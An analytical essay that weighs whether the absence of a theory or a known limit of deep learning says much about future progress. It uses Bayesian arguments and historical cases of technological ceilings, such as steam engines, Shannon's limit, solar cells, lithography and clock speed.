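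Nuvolari, in *Data for engineering design*, explains that Cornish mines had to ship their coal from Wales, which made fuel expensive. From 1811 the mine owners paid for a monthly publication, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, that listed the design and duty of the pumping engines in the county. Engineers could see which designs did best, copy them and make small changes. They also largely stopped patenting. Cornwall accounted for 9.38 per cent of British steam engine patents up to 1812 and only 0.89 per cent from 1813 to 1852, when its engines improved most. Nuvolari calls the careful records a substitute for theory, because they let engineers find good directions without knowing why those directions were good.

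Benchmarks, the standard public tests researchers use to compare models, serve a similar purpose in deep learning, and Simon and colleagues credit them with much of the last decade's progress. The parallel is weaker for methods, because the leading AI companies now publish little about how they train their models.

### What Carnot added

In 1824, in the middle of this progress, the French military engineer Sadi Carnot complained in *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* that the theory of steam engines was "very little understood" and that people were trying to improve them "almost by chance". He asked whether the improvements had "an assignable limit", which is close to the question people now ask about deep learning.

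Carnot noticed that an engine does work only when heat passes from something hot to something cold. He then imagined a perfect engine that could also run backwards, using work to carry heat from cold to hot. Suppose this engine does 10 units of work when a certain amount of heat passes from the furnace to the condenser. Run backwards, it needs 10 units to return that heat. If another engine could get 12 units from the same heat, 10 of them could drive the perfect engine backwards and put all the heat back in the furnace, leaving 2 units of free work in every cycle. That would be perpetual motion, which is impossible, so no engine can get more work from the same heat than the reversible one, whether it uses steam, air or mercury vapour.

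Carnot believed that heat was an indestructible fluid called caloric, which is false, but physicists later repaired the argument. In modern form, the largest share of heat that an engine can turn into work is

maximum efficiency = 1 − T(cold) / T(hot)

where both temperatures are measured from absolute zero. With steam at 100°C (373 kelvin) and a condenser at 40°C (313 kelvin), the ceiling is 16 per cent. With steam at 140°C it is 24 per cent. High-pressure steam is hotter, so the formula helps to explain why the Cornish engineers were right to use it.

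They had found this out without Carnot, whose work attracted little attention before his death in 1832, according to Wikipedia's *Nicolas Léonard Sadi Carnot*. *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023) describes how a theory of heat gradually developed and later helped engineers see why some engines were more efficient than others and which changes were worth pursuing.

The Cornish engine also offers some support for the premise. Nuvolari finds that it improved rapidly until about 1846, after which returns diminished. The best engines were still well below Carnot's limit on efficiency, so better engines were physically possible. A lack of theory may have contributed to the slowdown, but the limits of that particular design may have too.

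### When a missing theory does hold people back

Outside Cornwall, most British engineers preferred Watt's low-pressure engine until at least the late 1840s. Many didn't believe the Cornish figures, and Nuvolari attributes this partly to the lack of a theory that could account for them. In 1838 G. H. Palmer told the Institution of Civil Engineers that the reported duties were "surpassing the limits Nature has assigned steam to perform". His limit was based on the caloric theory of heat and was wrong. Fear of high-pressure steam and indifference to fuel consumption also slowed the spread of the Cornish engine.

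LeCun believes something similar happened to neural networks. He writes that researchers dropped them for more than ten years because nobody could guarantee that training would converge on a good solution, although it often did in practice. He worked on neural networks through those years, so he is not a neutral source. A shortage of data and computing power also held the networks back. But in both cases the lack of a theory put people off a method that worked. Deep learning no longer has that problem, since companies spend enormous sums on it without waiting for an explanation.

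Cryptography is a better example of trial and error falling short. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* compares the field before Claude Shannon, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman to alchemy. For centuries, people had to agree on a secret key before they could exchange messages in cipher. In 1976 Diffie and Hellman published a way to agree on a key over a line that an enemy was tapping, using a mathematical function that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. It is hard to see how anyone would have found this by adjusting older ciphers. Progress on some abilities in deep learning could likewise stall until someone has an idea that tinkering won't produce.

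### How strong is the evidence?

By Bayes' rule, the lack of a theory is evidence that progress will soon stall only if it is more probable before a stall than before further progress. Engineers had no accepted theory of the steam engine in 1811, just before 35 years of rapid gains, and they still had none in 1846, when the gains slowed.

For technologies in general, nobody in these debates has counted how many lacked a theory before they stalled, but we can still put an upper limit on the likelihood ratio. The probability of a missing theory if progress will stall is at most 1, so the ratio is at most 1 divided by the probability of a missing theory if progress will continue.

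LeCun's list is useful for estimating that second probability because both concern only successes. However, he chose his examples to win an argument, and there are counterexamples, such as the nuclear reactor, which physicists designed from theory. Suppose that only 70 per cent of the technologies that kept improving lacked a theory at a comparable stage. The ratio is then at most 1.43, so someone who had put the chance of a stall at 25 per cent should raise it to no more than 32 per cent. If the share was 90 per cent, the limit is 27 per cent.

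The higher share seems closer to the truth for a technology as young as deep learning because, as Simon and colleagues point out, major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop. A missing theory could double the odds of a stall only if at least half of the technologies that kept improving had a theory by this stage. Newcomen built his first steam engine in 1712, 112 years before Carnot's book came out.

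## How much does it tell us that no one has found a limit?

Engineers improved the steam engine for more than a century without a theory of how it worked, so the lack of a theory of deep learning is a poor reason to expect progress to stall. Researchers have also found no general limit on deep learning, but this is a good reason for optimism only if they would probably have found a limit if there were one.

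The answer depends on which limit we mean. Here, a limit is a ceiling that keeps deep learning, including designs nobody has invented yet, below human experts in most intellectual work.

### The detection probability

Let d be the detection probability, which is the chance that researchers would have identified a limit by now, and that the field would have accepted it, if one existed. Let f be the chance that the field would have accepted a limit by mistake if none existed. The probability of seeing no accepted limit is 1 − d if there is a limit and 1 − f if there isn't, so the likelihood ratio for a limit is

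(1 − d) / (1 − f)

Suppose the field never accepts a false limit, so f = 0. The table gives the probability that a limit exists, given that nobody has found one.

| Detection probability d | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18% | 47% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 33% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 2% | 9% | 29% |

Someone who thought a limit was as likely as not should barely change their estimate if d is 0.1, but should conclude that there is probably no limit if d is 0.9.

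The lack of an accepted limit is weaker evidence against there being one if f, the chance that researchers would accept a limit when there is none, is above zero. It probably is, since critics have announced several limits that later systems passed. With d = 0.5 and f = 0.2, the ratio is 0.625, and a 50 per cent belief that there is a limit falls to 38 per cent instead of 33. If f equals d, researchers are equally likely to accept a limit whether or not there is one, so the fact that they haven't accepted one is not evidence either way.

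The ratio is greater than 1 only if f is greater than d, so the failure to find a limit is hardly ever evidence that one exists. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* recounts a notorious example of treating a lack of evidence for something as a sign that it exists. In February 1942 the California politician Earl Warren told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was the most ominous sign of all, because it convinced him that they were waiting for the right moment. His reasoning would hold only if sabotage were more likely without a plot than with one. Anyone who thinks a limit must be severe because nobody has found it is making the same mistake.

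### Arguments from ignorance

Reasoning from a lack of evidence has had a bad reputation since John Locke, and logic textbooks list the "argument from ignorance" as a fallacy. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argue that the textbook examples are weak arguments rather than unsound ones.

Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, compare two of these arguments, one that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't, and one that a drug is safe because nobody has found any side effects. The drug argument is better because a proper trial would probably reveal side effects, whereas we have no good test for ghosts. A test's sensitivity is the chance that it finds something that is there, and its selectivity is the chance that it finds nothing when nothing is there. For the search for limits,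 the sensitivity is d and the selectivity is 1 − f.

If the starting odds are even, a positive result is more convincing than a negative one whenever selectivity is higher than sensitivity and the two add up to more than 1. Suppose sensitivity is 0.5 (d = 0.5) and selectivity is 0.95 (f = 0.05). An accepted limit would then raise the probability that a limit exists from 50 per cent to 91 per cent, while the lack of one would lower it only to 34 per cent.

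People's intuitions roughly follow this pattern. Hahn and colleagues had 73 students and staff at Cardiff University read short dialogues and rate, from 0 to 10, how convinced one of the characters should be. Arguments from positive evidence averaged 4.53 and those from negative evidence 4.27. The source's reliability mattered much more, with averages of 5.58 for good sources and 3.21 for poor ones.

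How much we can infer from a missing result also depends on how complete the record is. A railway timetable is nearly complete, so if it leaves out a station, the train doesn't stop there. The published theorems about neural networks are far less complete, so the fact that no one has found a limit tells us very little about whether one exists.

### When to expect evidence

Geologists argued over the same problem in the 1890s. Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* traces the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" to an 1895 paper on glaciers, which credited it to the geologist Dugald Bell. Two years later, Bell himself used an absence of evidence to argue against geologists who thought that the sea had once covered the land and that drifting ice had dropped the foreign boulders there. He said a sea that high would have left traces all over the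 country, but hardly any had been found.

The philosopher Elliott Sober put the principle in Bayesian form in 2009. Failing to find something is strong evidence that it doesn't exist if we had every reason to expect to find it. Otherwise the failure is still evidence, but so weak that ignoring it often seems harmless. Palaeontologists thought that the coelacanth, a large fish, had died out in the Cretaceous period because they had found no later fossils, but in 1938 somebody caught a live one off South Africa. Most animals leave no fossils, so the gap in the record was never good evidence of extinction.

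Brewer argues that failing to find something can be worth acting on, even when it is only weak evidence that the thing doesn't exist. Certain rocks are thought to form only where one plate of the Earth's crust slides beneath another, and they are almost entirely missing from layers more than about a billion years old. Some geologists infer that the plates began moving as they do now after that time. The inference is risky because very old evidence often disappears, but geologists who disagree have to explain what happened to the missing rocks. Assuming that deep learning has no limit could be useful in the same way, because doubters would have to say what the limit is and why nobody has noticed it. This is a reason to investigate the assumption, but it doesn't make the assumption more likely to be true.

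### Why current theory would miss most limits

For deep learning, d is probably low, because proving a general limit would require three things. First, researchers would have to define the task mathematically. They can do this for the lamp that depends on a hidden group of switches, so they can prove that gradient descent fails on it, but nobody has an equally exact definition of diagnosing a patient or running a company. Second, they would have to know which functions training can reach on real data, which they can now work out only for simplified networks. Third, their result would have to cover future designs. If they had an even chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others, d would be one in eight, and a 50 per cent belief that a limit exists would fall only to 47 per cent.

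Proven guarantees of generalisation don't raise d, because they put no ceiling on performance. Experiments can reveal limits, but mostly those of the models researchers test. A ceiling far above current performance may have no effect on today's results. The lack of a plateau so far therefore rules out a ceiling below the present level, but is much weaker evidence against higher ones.

Some limits would be easier to find than others. Suppose that if a limit exists, there is a 20 per cent chance that it follows from well-understood mathematics or physics, in which case researchers would have found it with probability 0.8. Otherwise it depends on the details of training, and they would have found it with probability 0.1. Then d is 0.24, and finding no limit lowers a 50 per cent belief that one exists to 43 per cent. It also lowers the chance that a limit, if there is one, follows from well-understood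 mathematics or physics, from 20 per cent to 5. So if deep learning has a limit, it is probably one that current theory is bad at finding.

### What would raise the detection probability?

The failure to find a limit would tell us more if theorists showed that their methods can find limits that somebody else has already measured. For example, engineers could train twenty small networks until they stopped improving, and keep the results secret while theorists predicted where each would stop. If the theorists got eighteen right, their failure to find a limit on larger networks would be much stronger evidence than it is now that there isn't one.

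The geologist Robert Stern uses a similar check on the record of plate movement. He argues that if evidence has survived from before and after a gap, evidence from the gap would have survived too. Theorists would have a weaker argument, because they would have results for small networks but none for networks larger than those in question.

More searches would also help, if they differ. In an experiment by Oaksford and Hahn, people were more convinced that an effect didn't exist when 50 studies had failed to find it than when one had. If twenty independent attempts each had a 10 per cent chance of finding a limit, there would be an 88 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. But if all twenty relied on the same inadequate theory, they would be little more likely to succeed than a single attempt. Many people now work on deep learning, but most are trying to improve networks, and few are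 trying to prove that networks will stop improving.

### The no-alternatives argument

Physicists were confident of the Higgs mechanism, which explains how elementary particles get their mass, long before experiments could test it. One reason was that nobody had found another theory that fitted the data. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, prove that this kind of confidence can be rational. Let T be the statement that a theory agrees with all past and future observations, and F the statement that scientists have looked hard for an alternative and not found one. Their theorem is

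P(T | F) > P(T)

It holds under the following conditions:

- If we knew how many alternatives existed, F would tell us nothing more about T.
- The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives.
- A larger number of alternatives never makes F or T more probable, and greater difficulty never makes F less probable.
- For at least one pair of numbers that we consider possible, the smaller number makes both F and T more probable.

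The proof compares the possible numbers of alternatives two at a time. F favours the smaller number in each pair, and the smaller number favours T, so F favours T. The theorem still holds if there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as we aren't certain that there are.

For deep learning, the theory is that progress will continue until networks match human experts. An alternative would explain both why networks do as well as they do and why they will stop short of that. Nobody has produced one, so by the theorem we should be somewhat more confident that progress will continue.

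But a failed search may only show that the search is hard, as Dawid and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose there are either four alternatives or none, with equal probability, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. Progress continues with probability 0.9 if there are no alternatives and 0.2 if there are four. If there are four, researchers miss them all with probability 0.2 when the problem is easy and 0.9 when it is hard. If they find none, the probability of continued progress rises from 55 to 65 per cent, and the probability that the problem is hard rises slightly more, from 50 to 61 per cent.

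We already have good reason to think that finding a limit is hard, since researchers can't fully explain even the networks they have. If we were certain from the start that it was hard, the failure to find one would raise the probability of continued progress from 55 per cent to only 57, compared with 78 if we were certain that it was easy.

In *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, Herzberg (2014) examined the assumption that difficulty is independent of the number of alternatives, and proved a more general version of the theorem. Tushar Menon objected that the argument makes a significant difference only if we choose implausible starting probabilities for the number of alternatives. *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* replies that the necessary probabilities are plausible in a successful research field. Dawid and colleagues suggest basing these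 probabilities on the record of similar theories, since a field whose only candidate keeps passing its tests probably had few alternatives to it. Neither suggestion helps much with deep learning, because theorists have no long record of successful predictions about where networks stop improving.

### Nobody has proved the opposite either

Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, use nearly the same mathematics to show that failing to find a good argument for a claim can count against it. They also raise the serious objection that this reasoning often works equally well against the opposite claim. Nobody has proved either that deep learning has a limit or that it has none, and counting only one of these failures would mean ignoring relevant evidence.

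No one has shown either that a limit exists or that none does. Let d be the chance that somebody would have proved by now that a limit exists, if one does, and e the chance that somebody would have proved that none exists, if none does. If nobody ever accepts a false proof, the likelihood ratio for a limit is (1 − d) / (1 − e). If d and e are both 0.3, the ratio is 1, and the two failures leave the belief in a limit unchanged. If d is 0.3 and e is 0.05, a belief of 50 per cent in a limit falls to 42 per cent.

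Eva and Hartmann think we can sometimes ignore the arguments on one side, using an example from the philosopher N. R. Hanson. The only "proof" that green goblins don't exist is that nobody has a good reason to think they do, so there are no separate arguments against goblins to look for. Deep learning is different, because building a system that matches human experts at most intellectual work would obviously prove that it has no limit below them. Until somebody builds a system that the field accepts as doing this, its absence is weak evidence for a limit, just as the lack of a limit result is weak evidence against one.

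### Towers and balloons

Others think it tells us more that no one has found a limit. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, written just before he joined the AI company Anthropic, discusses a popular analogy for the limits of language models. Taller towers get you closer to the moon, but no tower will reach it. A hot-air balloon goes much higher but still won't get there, so eventually you have to invent the rocket. The analogy suggests that language models might, like the balloon, go much further than earlier methods and still fall short.

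Carlini used to believe this. He now objects that physical laws explain why towers and balloons fail to reach the moon. A balloon rises only while it weighs less than the air it displaces, and air gets thinner with height, so it stops a few tens of kilometres up, while the moon is about 384,000 kilometres away. No such law exists for language models, and Carlini regards the limits that people propose for them as assumptions.

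He is right that the analogy assumes what it is meant to prove. But the lack of a known law is weak evidence that there is no limit, because people may know too little to have discovered the law. In Francis Godwin's story *The Man in the Moone*, published in 1638, a team of birds carries a man to the moon. Falling air pressure limits how high birds can fly, but nobody could have raised that objection at the time, because the experiment that showed that pressure falls with height took place on a French mountain ten years later.

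Carlini wants people to have wide margins of error. He still believes that something fundamental will stop language models from improving exponentially, although he has "no earthly idea" what it will be. He reasons that anyone who scales something up by many orders of magnitude will probably run into problems they didn't foresee. He also describes how space exploration stalled even though no physical law required it to. NASA's share of the US federal budget rose about fortyfold in the seven years after 1958, then halved within another five, and the moon landings ended in 1972.

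Carlini isn't sure who has the burden of proof. It might be the person who predicts a machine that can do everything better than people. But after a trend has held across six orders of magnitude, it might be the person who says it won't hold for another three. Hahn and colleagues suggest a way around this question. They think that accusing someone of shifting the burden of proof labels an argument as weak without explaining why. The explanation depends on how probable the claim was to begin with and how likely a test was to detect the thing in question. For deep learning, the answer therefore depends again on d.

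Carlini also challenges people who believe in a fundamental limit to name in advance a specific task that would change their minds if a model could do it. This would make the failure to find a limit more informative. Once someone names a task, models either manage it or keep failing at it as they grow, and both results are evidence, whereas a vague feeling that there must be a limit is compatible with any result.

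### Would a ceiling just ahead be a coincidence?

In *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* (2022), the pseudonymous writer porby argues that a limit just beyond current abilities is unlikely. A transformer, the design behind most language models, does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can't divide arbitrarily large numbers in one step, because larger numbers take more work. It surprises porby that, despite this restriction, GPT-3, a transformer from 2020, could write working code and, with a little help, a consistent story. The writer also doesn't think that easy improvements are running out, since researchers with no theory to guide them keep finding improvements by following hunches. The transformer may not be essential either, because a network of a different design seemed to match it at similar sizes.

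If someone expects deep learning to stall soon, porby wants a theory that explains what networks can already do and shows why the same method can't do much more. The limit would have to lie above everything networks have managed and below the next important abilities. According to porby, few theories could put the limit in that range, and it would be odd if it happened to be right where the field is now.

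This is a version of the no-alternatives argument, and porby says outright that there are few alternatives. The demand for a theory has the weakness already described, because researchers have no complete theory of what networks can do now and so couldn't meet the demand even if a limit existed. The point about coincidence is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's ability to detect a limit.

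Suppose that deep learning has a ceiling and will reach it at some point in the next ten times that computing power grows tenfold. If the ceiling is equally likely to be reached during any of those ten increases, the chance that it is reached during the next one is 10 per cent. So even someone who is sure that a ceiling exists should give the field a 90 per cent chance of getting through the next tenfold increase without reaching it.

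The figure of 10 per cent depends on the range we chose, and would be 20 per cent over five orders of magnitude and 5 per cent over twenty. The model also assumes that there is a ceiling to find. Suppose instead that there is a 50 per cent chance of no ceiling in the ten orders. The chance that there is a ceiling in the next order is then 5 per cent. After five orders without a ceiling, the chance of one in the remaining five falls to 33 per cent, but the chance of one in the next order rises to almost 7 per cent, because fewer orders are left. In this model, continued progress makes a ceiling less likely overall but doesn't make the next tenfold increase more likely to succeed.

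### Does human text set the ceiling?

The best objection to porby's argument is that language models learn from text written by people, so they might stop near the level of the people who wrote it. A pupil who only imitates a teacher will end up no better than the teacher. A ceiling near human level would then be no coincidence, whereas the even spread treats human ability as a level like any other.

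Suppose we add to the model a 30 per cent chance that human text sets a ceiling within the next order of magnitude. Otherwise, the ceiling is equally likely to fall in any of the ten orders. The chance of reaching it in the next order is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 37 per cent.

Carlini's list of limits that people propose includes the claim that a model cannot outperform the people it learned from. He answers with research on chess. Language models trained only on games by weak human players learned to play better than any of those players. This can happen because weak players make different mistakes from one another. Suppose that in a certain position 40 per cent of them find the best move, and 10 per cent choose each of six bad ones. A model that has learned these frequencies and always chooses the most common move will play the best one. The method fails when most of the players make the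 same mistake, so a model may outperform the people it learned from and still share their misconceptions.

Predicting text can also be harder than writing it. A chemist who reports an experiment copies a number from an instrument, but a model that has never seen the result can predict it reliably only by working out the chemistry. According to porby, the model's real task is to become much better than people at predicting tokens, and the abilities we notice are incidental. In principle, an author's skill therefore doesn't limit what a model can learn from the author's text. However, a model that could work out the chemistry might still write like an ordinary chemist when someone asks it for a paper, because it learned to predict ordinary papers. Developers need another method to get better answers from it.

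Reinforcement learning can do this, because it rewards a model for succeeding instead of for writing what people would write. Carlini's example is r1, a model from January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek made it by training an earlier model, v3, in this way on hard problems. He sees little fundamental difference between this method and that of AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. In Go the reward depends only on who wins, so human skill doesn't limit how well the program can play.

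This reply is strongest where a program can check the answer, but there is no quick test for a legal strategy or a theory of history. If people rate the answers instead, their judgement may become the new limit, although recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one.

The model also has to succeed occasionally before there is anything to reward. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 63 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts. If it solves the problem once in a billion attempts, the chance of a success in 1,000 attempts is one in a million. Training the model on human text beforehand makes successes common enough to learn from. Developers can then move on to harder problems as the model improves, but a problem with no easier steps leading up to it may stay out of reach.

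Human ability isn't an obvious place for progress to stop. Humans were the first on Earth to reach this level of intelligence, and porby sees no reason to think they are close to the best possible. For example, if you gained the ability to multiply like a calculator, you probably wouldn't have to lose some other ability in exchange.

How much these replies should lower the 30 per cent figure depends on the task. For mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, 5 per cent might be more reasonable, which would lower the chance of reaching a ceiling in the next order of magnitude from 37 per cent to 14.5 per cent. Where feedback is slow or experts disagree about what counts as a good answer, models still depend heavily on what people have written, and 30 per cent is easier to defend.

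## When were the ceilings of other technologies known in advance?

It is hard to judge from deep learning alone whether researchers would have found its limits by now, but other technologies offer a comparison. Engineers knew of some ceilings decades before approaching them. They also announced ceilings that turned out to be false, and failed to predict at least one real ceiling.

### Shannon's limit on communication

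In 1948 the American mathematician Claude Shannon proved how fast anyone can send data over a noisy channel, such as a radio link. If the channel has a bandwidth of W hertz and the signal is SNR times as powerful as the noise, data can arrive almost free of errors only at a rate R that satisfies

R < W log₂(1 + SNR)

The limit is about 30,000 bits per second for a telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as powerful as the noise. The proof covers every possible code, or scheme for adding redundancy so the receiver can correct errors.

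Shannon also proved that codes close to the limit exist, but he didn't show how to build a practical one. His argument was that a long code chosen at random would almost certainly come close to the limit. Nobody could use a random code, though, because the receiver would have to compare the signal with every possible message, and there are more possible 1,000-bit messages than atoms in the observable universe.

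Costello and Forney (2006), in *Channel Coding*, describe how engineers approached Shannon's limit. At an error rate of one bit in 100,000, sending data without a code takes about six times the minimum signal power set by that limit. NASA's standard code of the 1970s needed 78 per cent more power than the limit. The turbo codes that French engineers presented in 1993 needed only 17 per cent more, and a later code came within 1 per cent in simulations.

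Many specialists thought the French engineers had made a mistake. According to MIT News, earlier codes had kept hitting a barrier called the computational cutoff rate, which in practice might be only half of Shannon's limit. Like Shannon's limit, the cutoff rate had a proof behind it, but Costello and Forney explain that this proof applied to sequential decoding, in which the receiver searches through possible messages step by step. Turbo codes instead use two simple decoders that repeatedly exchange estimates of each bit, so Shannon's limit applied to them but the cutoff rate did not.

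Engineers can also exceed one channel's Shannon limit by switching to a different channel. In 1994 a new standard let modems send 28,800 bits per second over ordinary telephone lines, and engineers later raised this to 33,600. The 1998 standard allowed up to 56,000 by connecting directly to the telephone network's digital links. This didn't contradict the theorem, because the digital links were a different channel.

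### Wind turbines and solar cells

A wind turbine takes energy from the air by slowing it down. If it slows the air very little, it gets little energy, but if it slows the air too much, most of the wind flows around it. Lecture notes from Queen Mary University of London derive the best compromise. If the wind has lost a fraction a of its speed when it reaches the rotor, the turbine captures this share of the energy in the wind:

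share captured = 4a(1 − a)²

The share is 32 per cent at a = 0.1 and 50 per cent at a = 0.5. It peaks at 16/27, or about 59 per cent, when a = 1/3. This maximum is called the Betz limit, after the German scientist who published it in 1920. *The Lanchester–Betz–Joukowsky limit* (van Kuik, 2007) notes that Frederick Lanchester in Britain had derived the same maximum. The argument treats the rotor as an ideal disc in open air, so it applies whatever the number or shape of the blades. A duct around the rotor can raise the output above 59 per cent of the energy in the wind crossing the rotor's area, but only by drawing in air from a wider area.

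William Shockley and Hans Queisser published a similar limit on the efficiency of solar cells in 1961. It assumes that the cell has a single junction, the boundary between two layers of semiconductor where light produces a voltage. The energy needed to free an electron in the material is called its band gap. If the gap is 1.1 units, a light particle carrying 1 unit passes through unused, while one carrying 3 units delivers 1.1 and loses the rest as heat. A smaller gap lets the cell use more of the light but wastes more of each particle's energy. The cell also loses some energy because it must emit light itself. With the best possible gap, such a cell can turn at most about 33.7 per cent of the energy in ordinary sunlight into electricity.

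Single-junction cells remain below the limit after 65 years. pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026) gives record efficiencies of 28.1 per cent for silicon and 28.0 per cent for perovskites, a newer family of crystals. The record chart from NLR, an American government laboratory, lists gallium arsenide at 29.1 per cent. But engineers have exceeded the single-junction limit by adding a second junction. A cell with a layer of perovskite on top of silicon has reached 35.2 per cent. The perovskite absorbs the high-energy light and lets the rest through to the silicon, so less energy turns into heat.

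### The propeller near the speed of sound

Theory also predicted a limit on propellers before aircraft flew fast enough to reach it. A propeller's tip moves forward with the aircraft while it spins, so it travels faster than the aircraft. When the tip nears the speed of sound, shock waves form on the blades, drag rises sharply and the propeller wastes more of the engine's power.

Engineers could slow the spin with gears. Time reported that the B-29 bomber's 16-foot propellers turned at a third of the engine's speed. If the engine ran at 2,800 revolutions per minute, the tips would circle at about 780 feet per second, instead of more than 2,300 without gears. But the tips also move forward with the plane, and gears don't reduce that motion. At 350 miles per hour, the two motions combine into a tip speed of about 935 feet per second. At 500 miles per hour, it is about 1,070, which is faster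 than sound at 30,000 feet.

The historian Edward Constant used the term "presumptive anomaly" for a case in which science implies that a technology that works well now will fail under future conditions. *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) cites his account of how such anomalies led aerospace engineers to predict the limits of the piston engine. Some of them turned to the jet engine, which first powered an aeroplane in 1939. The fastest piston-engined aeroplanes have since reached only a little over 500 miles per hour in level flight.

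The prediction was disputed at the time. *Air Reactions to Objects Moving at Rates Above the Velocity of Sound* describes a general belief among aeronautical engineers that the speed of sound was a physical limit for propeller tips, and argues against it. Tips can go faster than sound, but they lose enough efficiency that jets were the better choice for fast aircraft.

### Optical lithography

Chip makers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The finer the pattern, the more transistors fit on the chip. The smallest feature that a machine can print is

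smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength / NA

NA, the numerical aperture, is a measure of the size of the lens, and k₁ depends on the coating and the rest of the process. Henderson found that experts in the late 1970s used this formula to predict that optical lithography would reach its limit at about 1.4 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). They expected X-rays or electron beams to replace it within a few years.

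The experts assumed that the numerical aperture (NA) could not exceed 0.167, for two reasons. The machines of the time used mirrors, and it was hard to raise the NA of mirrors above that value. Chip makers also wanted the image to stay sharp over a depth three times the size of the smallest feature. The smallest feature is k₁ × wavelength / NA and the depth is 0.5 × wavelength / NA², so if k₁ is 1, this requirement gives an NA of 0.167 at any wavelength.

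Both reasons turned out to be wrong. From 1978, manufacturers sold machines with glass lenses, which Nikon and Canon then improved far more than expected. Chip makers learned to work with a depth of focus only about as large as the smallest feature, which allowed an NA of 0.5. Better coatings and tighter process control also reduced k₁.

| Conditions | Wavelength (micrometres) | NA | k₁ | Smallest feature (micrometres) |
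|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines of the late 1970s | 0.436 | 0.167 | 1 | 2.6 |
| The limit predicted then | 0.24 | 0.167 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Larger lens | 0.24 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Larger lens and the best k₁ in research | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.24 |

By 1994 experts had moved the limit to about 0.2 micrometres and expected a replacement for optical lithography within three or four years, but they were wrong again. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, reports that manufacturers had extended the use of light with a wavelength of 0.193 micrometres to the "14-nanometre" generation of chips. The names of chip generations aren't exact measurements, but Flagello, in *Forecasting Optical Lithography*, also describes mass production of features about 0.01 micrometres across, a twentieth of the wavelength.

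One term in the formula, k₁, has a firm lower limit of 1/4. But Optics & Photonics News' *A Roadmap for Optical Lithography* points out that this limit applies only if the manufacturer patterns the coating in a single step. Manufacturers can get around it by printing every second line first and then the lines in between.

These mistakes were expensive. IBM alone spent over a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. According to SemiWiki, that work depended on the false assumption that optical methods would reach their limit at 0.25 micrometres. Forecasts for another successor to optical methods, extreme ultraviolet light, were too optimistic. Hogan reported in 2002 that the industry expected to use it in its most advanced tools by the end of the decade, but EEJournal reported in 2014 that the industry was still waiting. Mass production began only around 2019.

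### Magnetic disks

Disk drives store each bit in a small magnetised patch, and engineers measure their progress in bits per square inch. In a 2000 review for IBM, *The future of magnetic data storage technology*, Thompson and Best listed earlier forecasts that density would peak at 2 million, 7 million and 130 million bits per square inch, and called such attempts "dismal failures". The best drives by then held about 10 billion bits per square inch.

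A later forecast had better physics behind it. Each patch contains several hundred magnetic grains, and heat can reverse a grain's magnetisation if the grain is too small. The average time before this happens is roughly

time = 10⁻⁹ seconds × e^(KV/kT)

where KV is the magnetic energy stored in the grain, which is proportional to its volume V, and kT is a measure of the energy of heat. If KV is 40 times kT, the grain lasts about seven years. Halving its volume reduces that to half a second.

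Halving every dimension of the magnetic grains on a disk makes room for four times as many bits but leaves each grain with an eighth of its volume. Weller and Doerner report that Charap and colleagues used this scaling to predict that disks would become unstable at about 40 billion bits per square inch.

Grains that are too small do lose their magnetisation, but the figure of 40 billion assumed that engineers would shrink everything in proportion and keep the same materials. Thompson and Best noted that engineers had never quite done this. Engineers could raise K with materials that were harder to magnetise, make the patches closer to square, and use better error-correcting codes. Allowing for these changes, Thompson and Best expected the limit to be between 100 and 200 billion.

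That was a much better forecast. The IEEE Magnetics Society's *Assault on Storage Density of 1 Terabit per Square Inch and Beyond* records that disks of the same general type passed 50 billion bits per square inch in products and 100 billion in the laboratory, but needed new materials to go much further. The industry then switched to magnetising the grains at right angles to the disk's surface. Semiconductor Digest gives an expected range of 500 to 1,000 billion for that design, and suggests heating the disk during writing as one way to go further. Disks now on sale hold more than 1,000 billion bits per square inch.

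### The limit on clock speed that forecasters missed

A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles it completes per second. During the 1990s it rose from about 33 million (33 megahertz) to more than 500 million, and engineers had a theory of why it could keep rising. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM had shown how to make transistors smaller and faster without making the chip hotter. The power that a transistor uses in switching is proportional to

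C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance, V the voltage and f the clock speed. Suppose engineers shrink the transistor to 0.7 times its former width. C and V also fall to 0.7 of their former values, while f rises by a factor of 1/0.7. Power then falls by about half, and so does the transistor's area, so the chip gives off no more heat per square millimetre.

This depends on lowering the voltage every time. If the voltage stays the same, each transistor uses as much power as before in half the area, so the heat per square millimetre doubles. In the early 2000s engineers could no longer lower the voltage fast enough. The insulating layer inside each transistor was only a few atoms thick, and transistors designed for low voltages leaked too much current when they were supposed to be off.

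Markov reports that the industry's official roadmap forecast speeds of 10 gigahertz for the 45-nanometre generation of chips, but when those chips arrived in 2007 they ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz. Intel had abruptly cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor in 2004 because it ran too hot for ordinary cooling. Markov thinks the forecasters overlooked important limits and relied on solutions that nobody had yet developed. The lithography experts had made the opposite mistake by underestimating their colleagues.

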